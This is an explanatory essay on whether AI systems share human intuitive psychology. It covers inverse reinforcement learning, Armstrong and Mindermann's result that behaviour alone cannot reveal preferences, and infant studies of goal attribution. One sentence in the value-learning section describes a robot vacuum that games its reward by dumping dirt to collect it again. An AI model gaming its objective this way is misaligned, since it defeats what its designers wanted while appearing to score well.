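# Whether AI systems share human intuitive psychology, and why it matters for inferring intentions

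## What is intuitive psychology, and how does it bear on learning what people want?

Intuitive psychology is the everyday, largely automatic understanding of other people as agents with goals, preferences and beliefs. People use it to interpret even very small actions. Suppose a woman reaches past a blue cup and picks up a red one further away. A camera would record only an arm passing one object and grasping another, but an onlooker sees her go for the red cup, and will probably infer that she prefers it to the blue one and believes it contains something worth drinking. The onlooker also assumes that she noticed the blue cup, could have taken it, and did not pick up the red one by mistake.

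This inference depends heavily on the assumption of competence. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people assume others act to maximise reward minus cost. If R is how much the woman values a cup and C is the effort of reaching it, her choice of the red cup implies that R(red) − C(red) > R(blue) − C(blue). The red cup takes more effort to reach, so an onlooker can infer from a single reach that she values it more, and that the difference in value exceeds the extra effort. But the reach is not evidence for the assumption itself. She would make the same movement if she had overlooked the blue cup or wrongly believed it was dirty, and then the conclusion about her tastes would not follow.

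Researchers also use the term commonsense psychology, which Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, define as an understanding of the intentions, goals, preferences and rationality behind what agents do. Its simplest part is goal attribution, which means treating an observed movement as aimed at an object or outcome. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, including beliefs that differ from one's own, and to use them to explain and predict action. The term dates to 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee had a theory of mind (*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*). Julian Jara-Ettinger gives an example in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019). You wait for a friend in a coffee shop and she does not come. Then you remember that the shop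 has a second branch next to her office, and you conclude that she is sitting there wondering where you are. To conclude this, you have to attribute to her a belief about the meeting place that you do not hold.

A prior is what an observer assumes before seeing the evidence. It can be innate, learned or built in by a designer. Part of the onlooker's prior in the kitchen is that people take the easier option unless they gain something from a harder one, and that they usually notice what is in front of them.

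### Heider and Simmel's film

Observers add so much of their own interpretation to what they see that they attribute goals even to moving cardboard shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes using cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The only other object is a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The two triangles collide several times while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows it in, the small one opens the door, and the disc comes out. The small triangle and disc circle the rectangle with the large triangle behind them, then leave the frame. The large triangle then strikes the rectangle's walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used a few human words in their own list of scenes because they found a purely geometrical description too complicated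 to follow.

They asked a first group of 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described moving shapes, though near the end she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In a common version, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. A second group of 36 was told to see the shapes as persons, so it proves little that they did. Their agreement about character is more informative, since 35 used words such as aggressive, mean or bully for the large triangle, and 33 thought the disc had gone indoors out of fear or for protection.

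Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film produced these interpretations, and they found that a movement on its own was often ambiguous. When the large triangle and the door move together in contact, the motion doesn't show which is pushing which. Every viewer saw the triangle pushing the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the triangles and the disc move by themselves and the door never does. Motion reveals even less about motives. The disc might enter the rectangle to hide, to look for something, or because the large triangle forced it in. Of the 14 viewers in the first group who gave a cause, 11 said the disc was hiding or running for shelter, presumably because a fight was going on beside it. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely, from a prisoner and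 his executioner to parents quarrelling over a child.

The triangle wanted nothing, so none of these viewers was right or wrong about what it wanted. The film helps to separate three questions about any observer, human or machine: whether it predicts behaviour, whether it attributes the mental states that people would attribute, and whether those attributions are true. A viewer could correctly guess the next movement, agree with everyone else about the bully, and still be describing a mind that does not exist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the intentions people see in conversational programs can come from the observer's own dispositions. Researchers still use triangle films as tests. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give frames from later triangle films to vision-language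 models, which are large pretrained models that take images or video as well as text.

### Predicting people and learning what they want

There is a right answer about what the woman with the cups wants, and it matters a great deal to anyone who means to act on it. Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence, instead of having its designers write the objective by hand. Handwritten objectives easily go wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up can score highest by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again.

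One much-studied approach is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for how good a situation or action is, and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They consider the reward a better definition of a task than the behaviour, because it is shorter and transfers better (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A program that copies a driver's steering may fail on an unfamiliar road, whereas one that has learned how the driver trades speed against safety can plan for it. This definition relies on a strong prior about the driver, namely that the observed driving is optimal.

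Jara-Ettinger argues that human theory of mind can take the form of inverse reinforcement learning. People predict someone's actions by running a mental model of her beliefs and desires forwards, and infer those beliefs and desires by running it backwards. On that account, the onlooker in the kitchen and the machine face the same problem, and its main difficulty is that many combinations of belief and desire fit the same action. A person on the way to a café may want coffee or the company of friends, and may skip a better café because of a meeting. Jara-Ettinger concludes that a machine needs strong expectations about the kinds of rewards people pursue and the settings in which they pursue them.

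A system can predict behaviour well without intuitive psychology. Stojnić and colleagues observe that most machine-learning algorithms predict actions such as clicks and likes directly, without inferring the goals behind them. In an essay on goal inference, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power. The table would leave nothing to predict about the person's behaviour, but we would still have to work out what the person wants. Christiano calls finding any reasonable answer, even with these resources, the "easy" version of the problem, and considers it wide open.

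The table also contains the person's mistakes. If the woman reached for the red cup because she misremembered which one held her tea, the table includes that reach, and a robot that works from the table will hand her the wrong cup. To do better for her than she would do for herself, the robot needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are errors. Predicting her behaviour more accurately does not provide such a model, because a perfect predictor would reproduce her errors too. Christiano grants that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company. More generally, a formal proof shows that behaviour alone, in any quantity, does not determine what an agent wants.

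### Start-up software, or enough data

If behaviour cannot supply the assumptions, cognitive scientists would naturally look to the ones children use. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue that human learning builds on "start-up software", capacities present early in development that make later learning fast. They concentrate on intuitive physics, such as the expectation that solid objects persist and do not pass through each other, and intuitive psychology, parts of which infants show before they can speak.

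"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite, an Atari game with ice floes to jump on and birds to avoid, as a running example. A newcomer who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without ever losing a life to one. DQN, the deep-learning system of the day, could not learn this way and trained for about 924 hours on each game. Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, each watched roughly two minutes of expert play online, and within twenty minutes of practice both had beaten the average score of the human expert used as DQN's benchmark. This is weak evidence for intuitive psychology in particular, because both were adults with long experience of the world, and the comparison does not separate what they learned by reading the expert's intentions from what they already knew about games.

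The better argument is that concepts of goal and belief help a system handle changes of circumstance. Suppose one character heads for a box and another blocks the way. A simple rule about movement can classify the blocker as hostile. But if the box contains something harmful and the first character doesn't know, the blocker looks like a protector. If the first character knows about the harm and wants the contents anyway, the blocker looks paternalistic. A system built on rules about movement needs another exception each time, while a system with concepts of goal and belief can apply the same few concepts to all of these cases. Lake and colleagues allowed that a network might approximate infants' reasoning without such concepts if it had a tremendous number of training examples, but they doubted that it would then cope with new settings as people do. They left open whether people are born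 with the concepts or learn them.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind replied to Lake and colleagues. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, including models of other minds, but preferred systems that learn these models from experience, with only very general assumptions built in. Designers can write a fair model of physics or theory of mind by hand because both have mature sciences behind them, but nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also noted that a hand-built model still depends on a great deal of data, which comes from the designer's own past. On this view, enough of the right experience can supply what Lake and colleagues call start-up software.

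In the DeepMind reply, Botvinick and colleagues hold that a model is valuable because it supports effective behaviour, whether or not it captures the truth. This argument is persuasive about engineering but less so about preferences. Judging a model by the behaviour it supports is sensible for a game with a score. But a model of what somebody wants can forecast her actions very well and still be wrong about her wishes, and there is no score to reveal the error.

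Early figures for how much data AI systems need to infer goals were discouraging. In 2019, Jara-Ettinger reported that the leading neural-network approach needed 32 million training examples to match a six-month-old. To learn that way by six months, an infant would need about 175,000 labelled episodes a day.

Developers train today's large language models on an enormous body of text, chiefly by having them predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then on example instructions and answers and people's ratings of their replies. Vision-language models also learn from images or video, often with accompanying text. Hardly anyone labels goals for these models, but novels, court reports and forum posts are full of explanations of who wanted what and why. However, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that text can under-represent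 common events, because people tend not to write them down. Few people would record that someone took the nearer cup, for example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting debate, which began when Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind had emerged in language models as a by-product of their training, a claim that others soon contested in its strong form.

### Same judgements, same process, same origin

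Part of that debate depends on what it would mean for a model to share human intuitive psychology. It could mean that the model makes the same judgements as people, such as attributing the same goal and preference to the woman at the table. It could mean that the model reaches those judgements by the same internal process. Or it could mean that the model's intuitive psychology has the same origin as people's, whatever mixture of evolution and early experience that is.

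Hu and colleagues distinguish judgements from process with an analogy from arithmetic. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, but it has not learned to multiply. They also imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its forehead when it sees its reflection. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but this does not show whether it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over language models arises because favourable studies mostly check whether the models' answers match people's, while critical ones look for differences in how the models reach them.

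Agreement with people on familiar cases is useful for learning preferences, but only to a limited extent, because a system that acts for people will meet situations that no test included, and what it infers there depends on the process it uses. Comparing that process with the human one is difficult because psychologists have not settled what the human one is. People may reason backward from actions using something like a theory of how minds produce them, they may imagine themselves in the other person's place, or they may react to visible cues more directly than either account implies. Even a system that matched the human process perfectly could make false attributions, since it would see a bully in a piece of cardboard, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did.

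Stojnić and colleagues list three accounts of where infants' knowledge of agents comes from or how it is organized: a unified set of abstract concepts, an intuitive grasp of mental states, or separate achievements that grow out of the infant's own experience of acting. A model that learned from text did not develop as an infant does, but that alone does not show that its process differs from the human one. An engineer can write a program that infers goals by finding the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. If people infer goals the same way, the program shares their process without having gone through any such development.

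## Why does behaviour alone not reveal what someone wants?

An engineer who writes a program to infer people's goals has to decide how rational those people are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the program cannot infer this from behaviour alone. They imagine an observer with something like Christiano's table, which knows a person's policy, a complete rule for what she does in each situation. The observer also knows how her surroundings work, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer.

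Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour, or policy π, with two components. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour. It includes everything between wanting and acting, such as beliefs, foresight, habits and lapses. A planner and a reward fit the policy when p(R) = π, and the observer has to find the right pair.

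Suppose the woman in the kitchen can take only the red cup or the blue one, and she takes the red one. At least three different pairs of beliefs and desires would explain her choice.

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | red |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | red |
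| Indifferent: takes red whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | red |

In the first case she wants the red cup and gets it. In the second she would rather have the blue one, but her own action works against that preference. In the third she wants nothing. A helpful robot should hand her the red cup in the first case and the blue one in the second, and in the third it has no reason to act.

Observing the woman in more situations does not help. Suppose the red cup is chipped the next day and she takes the blue one. The rational explanation now includes a reward for intact cups. The anti-rational explanation reverses the sign of that reward and still fits, and the indifferent planner's rule gets longer to cover the new case. The planners differ only in what she would do if she wanted something else. If she came to want the blue cup, a rational planner would have her take it, while the indifferent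 planner would still have her take the red one. To observe the difference, someone would have to change her reward without changing her planner, and know that they had done so.

For any policy π and any reward R, some planner p produces the policy from the reward. This theorem holds because a planner can output π whatever the reward is. To calculate how well R explains the behaviour, an observer has to sum over all planners, P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p)P(p), which requires a prior over planners, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

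They also work out how badly an AI could do if it acted without such a prior. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible on some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

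### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rule seems as if it should exclude the explanation that a woman reliably defeats her own aims, because that explanation looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

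Any pair of planner and reward that fits the policy provides a way to compute it, since a program can apply the planner to the reward. So K(π) is at most K(p,R) plus a small constant, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair is only slightly more complex than the policy, because it adds just an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of zero. It is therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

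The same is true of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. This pair describes a woman whose only desire is to do what she does. Reversing the sign of both parts gives another pair that is just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate because each merely restates the behaviour.

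The double reversal also works on the explanation we would consider correct. If a sensible planner and reward fit the woman's behaviour, so do their negatives, which add only two minus signs to the explanation. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single character. They also depend on how much extra length still counts as "about as simple". Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a mirror image that was ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for upper bounds on the constants for a similar reason. But the mirror image may be no longer than the sensible pair, because "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest", and a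 programmer can list penalties as easily as rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include that difference and many others like it. The degenerate pairs include none of this detail, because they describe people who are either always right or always completely wrong. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, they got different answers, and some people changed their minds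 after hearing an argument. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest has to come from another source.

One critic of the paper replied that an explanation can contain more information than the data without being longer to write down. We could use the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe to work out what would have happened under other conditions, which we could not do with only a history of events. Yet they may well be the shortest way to write that history. Similarly, if people's behaviour comes from wants and a flawed planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then have to contain them too.

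Armstrong answered that discovering physical laws is like discovering the policy, since both involve prediction, whereas dividing the policy into wants and errors is a further step. The critic was not convinced, and the objection weakens the conjecture, but it does not rule out the mirror image. A physicist can accept two descriptions that make the same predictions, but an AI that will act on a reward has to get its sign right.

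Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising slow programs as well as long ones. This does not help either, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself.

### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Researchers already knew that in inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions can explain the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the method with a branch of economics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. The two fields developed separately, but both assume that people maximise expected reward, and the same ambiguity arises in both. If that assumption holds, most of the ambiguity is either harmless or can be resolved.

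*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why behaviour may not reveal a person's rewards. The first is representational, since adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which action is best. The second is a lack of experiments. If someone always takes the red cup and it is always the nearest, they may be choosing it for its colour or for convenience, and we can find out which by moving the cups. The paper shows that a learner free to choose the environments can identify a reward defined on d states to within an error of ε, and that the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

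In a single environment, expert behaviour identifies the reward up to what mathematicians call a potential, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). For example, if the woman received a bonus for entering the kitchen and paid it back with interest on leaving, she would make the same choices, so we could not tell from them whether the bonus exists. Cao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

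All of these results assume that the planner is known. Amin and Singh's agents act optimally, and Cao and colleagues' agents deviate from optimal behaviour only through a known kind of randomness. If the planner could also be anti-rational, meaning that it minimises its reward, then the agent's actions in each new environment could still be explained by both the reward and its negative.

Newer work relaxes the assumption that people act competently but doesn't remove it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives conditions for recovering rewards from people who perform a task badly. The method needs a stated upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance, which is itself an assumption about how much of the behaviour is error.

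Such assumptions can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips from Google Maps. It improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It is safe to treat drivers' choices as roughly competent because few drivers want to arrive late, but the developers supplied that assumption themselves rather than learning it from the data.

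### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong's *Poker example*, which Xavier O'Rourke devised, involves only ordinary motives, unlike the case of anti-rational agents. In the version in Armstrong's paper with Mindermann, Alice is playing Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, and the better hand takes the money, or she can fold and let Bob have it.

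Alice may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and think that a big win would flatter him and make him more receptive later in the evening. Her actions depend on both what she wants and what she believes.

| | Believes she has the better hand | Believes Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win money | call | fold |
| Wants to lose to Bob | fold | call |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations of desire and belief, but both desires and both beliefs remain possible. She acts rationally in every cell of the table, so the difficulty arises even with a rational planner. Formally, beliefs are part of the planner, and uncertainty about them is enough to prevent an observer from identifying the reward.

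Asking Alice what she wants may not reveal the truth, because people have good reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual interest. Armstrong points out that watching her for longer might not help either, since an Alice who wanted Bob might have played hard all evening to make his final victory feel better earned. He concedes that in practice we could probably tell in the end, for instance by seeing what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards or hearing what she tells her closest friends.

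However, these observations help only if we assume that Alice believes what she has just seen and that people are fairly honest with close friends. Without such assumptions, Alice could want love and yet behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We would find her absurd as a human being, but her behaviour would give us no evidence that she didn't want love.

### Why people manage it anyway

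Many people reject the theorem at first, and their argument is reasonable. I can tell what my friend wants from how she behaves. She usually agrees when I tell her my guess, and I can use it to predict what she will do next. The theorem seems to rule out exactly this inference.

Armstrong's answer is that people share an evolved module for reading preferences. He imagines that each person has an empathy module E, which takes in someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of what she wants, and a prediction module that turns the estimate into a forecast. Evolution tends to reuse what it has, so the modules differ little from person to person. If H and J both observe K, then

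E_H(K's behaviour) ≈ E_J(K's behaviour) ≈ E_K(K's own deliberations).

The last term is there because K applies the same module to herself, with better access to her own thoughts. On this account, two observers agree about K because they process her behaviour the same way, and K agrees with them for the same reason. The forecasts succeed because the two modules evolved together.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives examples of judgements that nearly everyone accepts, usually including the person they describe. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A person who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

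Armstrong and Mindermann call such shared priors normative assumptions, since they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong explicitly states one such assumption, that if two people are both human, each one's model of the other's preferences and rationality is informative about what the other really wants. Someone who accepts this can infer preferences from behaviour. People do so every day without contradicting the theorem, because they use this assumption as well as the behaviour they observe.

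This explanation is plausible, but Armstrong offers no experiments on how the module develops. The theorem requires only that the assumptions come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour, so it leaves open whether they are innate. A child has wants and disappointments of her own, and she might understand other people by assuming that they are like her. She would need a reason to assume this, but that might require much weaker assumptions than a complete module does.

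The agreement between people also has limits. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain an action by the character of the person who did it, while Indians give more weight to circumstances. Armstrong expects the module to fail in unusual situations too, and thinks programmers often rely on it without noticing. For example, a programmer building a clickbait detector has to collect articles that people click on but do not really want to read. She cannot identify these from clicks alone, so she uses her own judgement, and the detector may work poorly for readers unlike her.

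Even universal agreement would not show that the judgements are true. Armstrong goes further and denies that there is an objective fact of the matter. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he extends an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that when we treat something as a rational agent, we adopt a stance to predict it. In Armstrong's view, attributing preferences is also a stance, which we adopt to work out what would satisfy someone. He claims that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong.

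The commenter Veedrac objected that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. He compared preferences to temperature, where we can choose whether the numbers on a scale rise or fall as things get hotter, but not which of two things is hotter. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to have them by our own standards.

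The theorem does not settle this dispute because it concerns policies, meaning what people do. It leaves open whether feelings or brain states determine what they want. Armstrong believes that even a complete description of someone's brain would need interpreting, but this is a separate philosophical claim that the proof does not establish.

### An observer without the module

To show how much the shared module contributes, Armstrong imagines an observer who lacks it, an alien anthropologist whose species speaks sincerely in public and under strong emotion. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and when upset than when calm. She concludes that their public, emotional statements are the sincere ones.

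She can find plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also defer to them, so their conduct matches the praise better than the mockery. Some people even write calmly that strong emotion is authentic, and she takes this as a rare moment of honesty from people in their insincere mode.

It would be hard to correct her. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she treats the explanation as a social convention and politely agrees. If he instead tries an emotional outburst in front of a crowd, it will seem odd to her because he planned it calmly in private. She then adds to her theory, correctly, that outbursts of this kind are insincere. All this time she may be predicting people's behaviour better than they can themselves, while attributing mental states to them that people would not.

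A reader suggested that she could choose facts that people have a motive to lie about, and test whether their public or private statements are more accurate. Armstrong replied that human psychologists who design such tests begin with roughly the same theory of mind as everyone else. She would at least learn from the experiment which statements about facts to trust. It would help her less with desires, because she has no independent record of what people want. She would have to assume that people who are honest about facts in private are also honest about their desires.

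Armstrong thinks the alien might be able to solve its problem with a few correct assumptions and a great deal of observation. He tells the story to warn that an AI may need stronger assumptions than its designers expect.

### Extracting the assumptions

Armstrong is still fairly optimistic about value learning in practice. People already make similar normative assumptions, so he proposes that designers extract these assumptions and give them to the AI. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he looks for them in passing thoughts such as "he's being silly" or "she's angry", which he treats as fragments of people's models of each other.

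He suggests three ways to identify these fragments. Researchers could examine the brain's internal models directly. They could look for regret and surprise, which indicate a gap between what someone expected and what happened. Or they could treat certain statements as roughly true, such as what a relaxed person confides to a computer in private.

One critic of this plan objected that the way people infer preferences is no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Suppose an AI studies onlookers as they judge what the woman in the kitchen wants. Their judgements are also behaviour, and they make mistakes. One of them may not have noticed that the blue cup was dirty. To learn the standards the onlookers judge by, the AI has to separate those standards from the mistakes, and the theorem applies to that problem as much as to the original one.

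Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than finding preferences directly, but denied that either task is hopeless. An AI could use the shared assumptions to interpret anyone, whereas learning one person's values would teach it little about anyone else's. He also regards the way people model each other as part of the definition of human values, so in his view there are no separate true values that these models could get wrong. This second reply will persuade only people who already doubt that preferences are objective.

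His strongest reply is that the theorem applies to outward behaviour, and researchers may be able to look inside the agent. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he returns to the poker table with two programs that estimate Alice's chance of winning. One estimates it from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both call in this hand, but the first seems to want money and the second seems to want to lose.

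This interpretation depends on what the parts of each program represent. The second program contains a number that changes with Bob's apparent confidence, which we have been calling Alice's chance of winning. But Alice may think that Bob is a habitual bluffer, so his confidence suggests weak cards. The number and the decision to call would then mean the opposite. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If the program raises its supposed estimate of Bob's hand after he turns out to have had strong cards, it probably is estimating his hand.

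The critic found this more specific but still incomplete. A person thinking about somebody else has a model of that person's wants alongside her own wants, and researchers would need a rule for telling them apart. The critic also expected most neuroscientists to say that such methods were more than ten years away. Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was still close to science fiction. Even so, the critic said they were more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

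The objection shows that the assumptions cannot be obtained from behaviour alone, whether that of the person who wants something or of the people judging her. It is less clear how much information designers would have to add. Armstrong estimates that two bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But other pairs that are almost as bad would then take their place, and he thinks that excluding all of those would more or less amount to specifying the sensible pair by hand.

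A much shorter addition might be enough for an AI that already understands human concepts. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests telling it to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. He expects this to come closer than other approaches but still to need refinement. The instruction to take the research as true is necessary because psychologists' writing is also human behaviour, and an AI could learn to predict every sentence of it without using it to decide what people want.

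## What do infants expect of other agents, and how much of it is innate?

If people share an evolved module for reading each other's wants, as Armstrong believes, signs of it should appear early in life. Developmental psychologists have spent about thirty years studying how early people begin to interpret what others do. They study infants because infants have had little time to learn about other people. Infants cannot yet say what they expect, so most of the experiments measure how long they look at things.

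### Looking time

Researchers usually use an observer's surprise to infer what it expected, a method called violation of expectation. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly, either a fixed number of times or until the infant loses interest, often defined as looking less than half as long over the last three showings as over the first three. The infant then sees two new events, one that fits the expectation under study and one that violates it. Each showing usually ends when the infant looks away for two seconds. If infants look longer at the event that violates the expectation, the experimenter concludes that they had that expectation.

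Infants also look longer at anything visually new, which could produce the same result. To guard against this, many experimenters design the unexpected event to look more like the event infants have already seen repeatedly than the expected event does. An infant who responded only to visual novelty would then look longer at the expected event.

Some critics still argue that the samples are too small to trust, or that infants are reacting to simple features such as brightness and motion. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested both objections by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, some about physical objects and others about agents. On average, infants looked at the unexpected event about two seconds longer than at the expected one, a difference of roughly 25 per cent, or 0.29 standard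 deviations. They looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies.

One check suggested that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but another showed no sign of this. Correcting for this bias reduced the effect to between 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations, still reliably above zero. To address the objection about simple features, Kunin and colleagues compared surprise with the response to visual novelty in the same infants. Infants who lost interest quickly during the repetitions reacted more strongly to a visual change, but no more strongly to an unexpected event. If surprise were just a response to visual novelty, these infants should have reacted more strongly to both.

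The method therefore measures a real but small effect. This effect is a group average and is a poor guide to what any one infant expects. Psychologists also can't tell from looking time alone which concept produced the surprise, so they have to vary the events to find out.

### Reaching for a toy

In 1998, Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment on goal attribution, which Woo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. An infant repeatedly sees a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The toys then swap places. In one test event, the person reaches to the same place as before and gets the ball. In the other, she reaches to the new place and gets the bear.

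Infants of six and nine months looked longer when she took the ball, even though her arm followed the familiar path. They seemed to have understood the original reach as an attempt to get the bear rather than to reach a particular spot. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. As a control, Woodward had a mechanical claw grasp the toy in front of six-month-olds, and an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch it in front of nine-month-olds. Neither group showed the pattern, so seeing a moving object touch a toy was not enough to produce it.

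Infants' own choices support the same conclusion. *Infant action understanding* describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds watched an experimenter reach for one of two objects, then imitated her goal when they could choose for themselves.

Woodward's display is ambiguous in the same way as the example of a red cup that is always the nearest. The person takes the same toy, a bear, from the same place each time, so she could be after either the toy or the place. An infant who expects her to reach for the bear when it is moved must already assume that people care more about objects than about locations.

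### Detours and effort

Infants also have expectations about how an agent will reach its goal. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds a computer-animated agent that jumped over an obstacle to reach its goal. They then removed the obstacle. In one test event the agent jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the goal. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer served a purpose.

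Other infants saw the same jumps, but the obstacle stood beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing. They did not show the same surprise when the agent went on jumping. Both groups were equally familiar with the jump, so familiarity does not explain the difference. The experiment is evidence that infants expect an agent to reach its goal by the route that takes the least effort its surroundings allow, which psychologists call the efficiency principle.

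An infant could satisfy this principle without thinking about minds at all. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, illustrates this with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation, which requires only an action, an outcome and the physical surroundings, and that children later extend it to include desires and beliefs. On this view, a one-year-old can correctly predict an agent's route without attributing to the agent the mental states that an adult would.

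An even simpler explanation is that the infants might know only that agents go straight when nothing is in the way. Or they might have learned during the experiment that this particular agent was efficient, or that the height of its jumps matched the height of the barrier. Liu and Spelke (2017) designed the experiments in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* to exclude these explanations. In the first experiment, 20 infants watched a red ball with a smiling face jump over barriers of three heights, always clearing them by the same margin. The barrier then became much lower than any the infants had seen. The ball either made a new, low jump over it or repeated its highest earlier jump. Both paths were curved, so a rule about straight lines could not distinguish them. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for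 11.4.

In a second experiment, Liu and Spelke kept the movements but put the barriers beyond the goal, to check whether the infants had just enjoyed high, fast jumps. In a third, the ball first jumped high for no reason and then faced a real barrier. Infants still expected it to take the low path. They could not have learned this from the ball's earlier jumps, which had all been wasteful.

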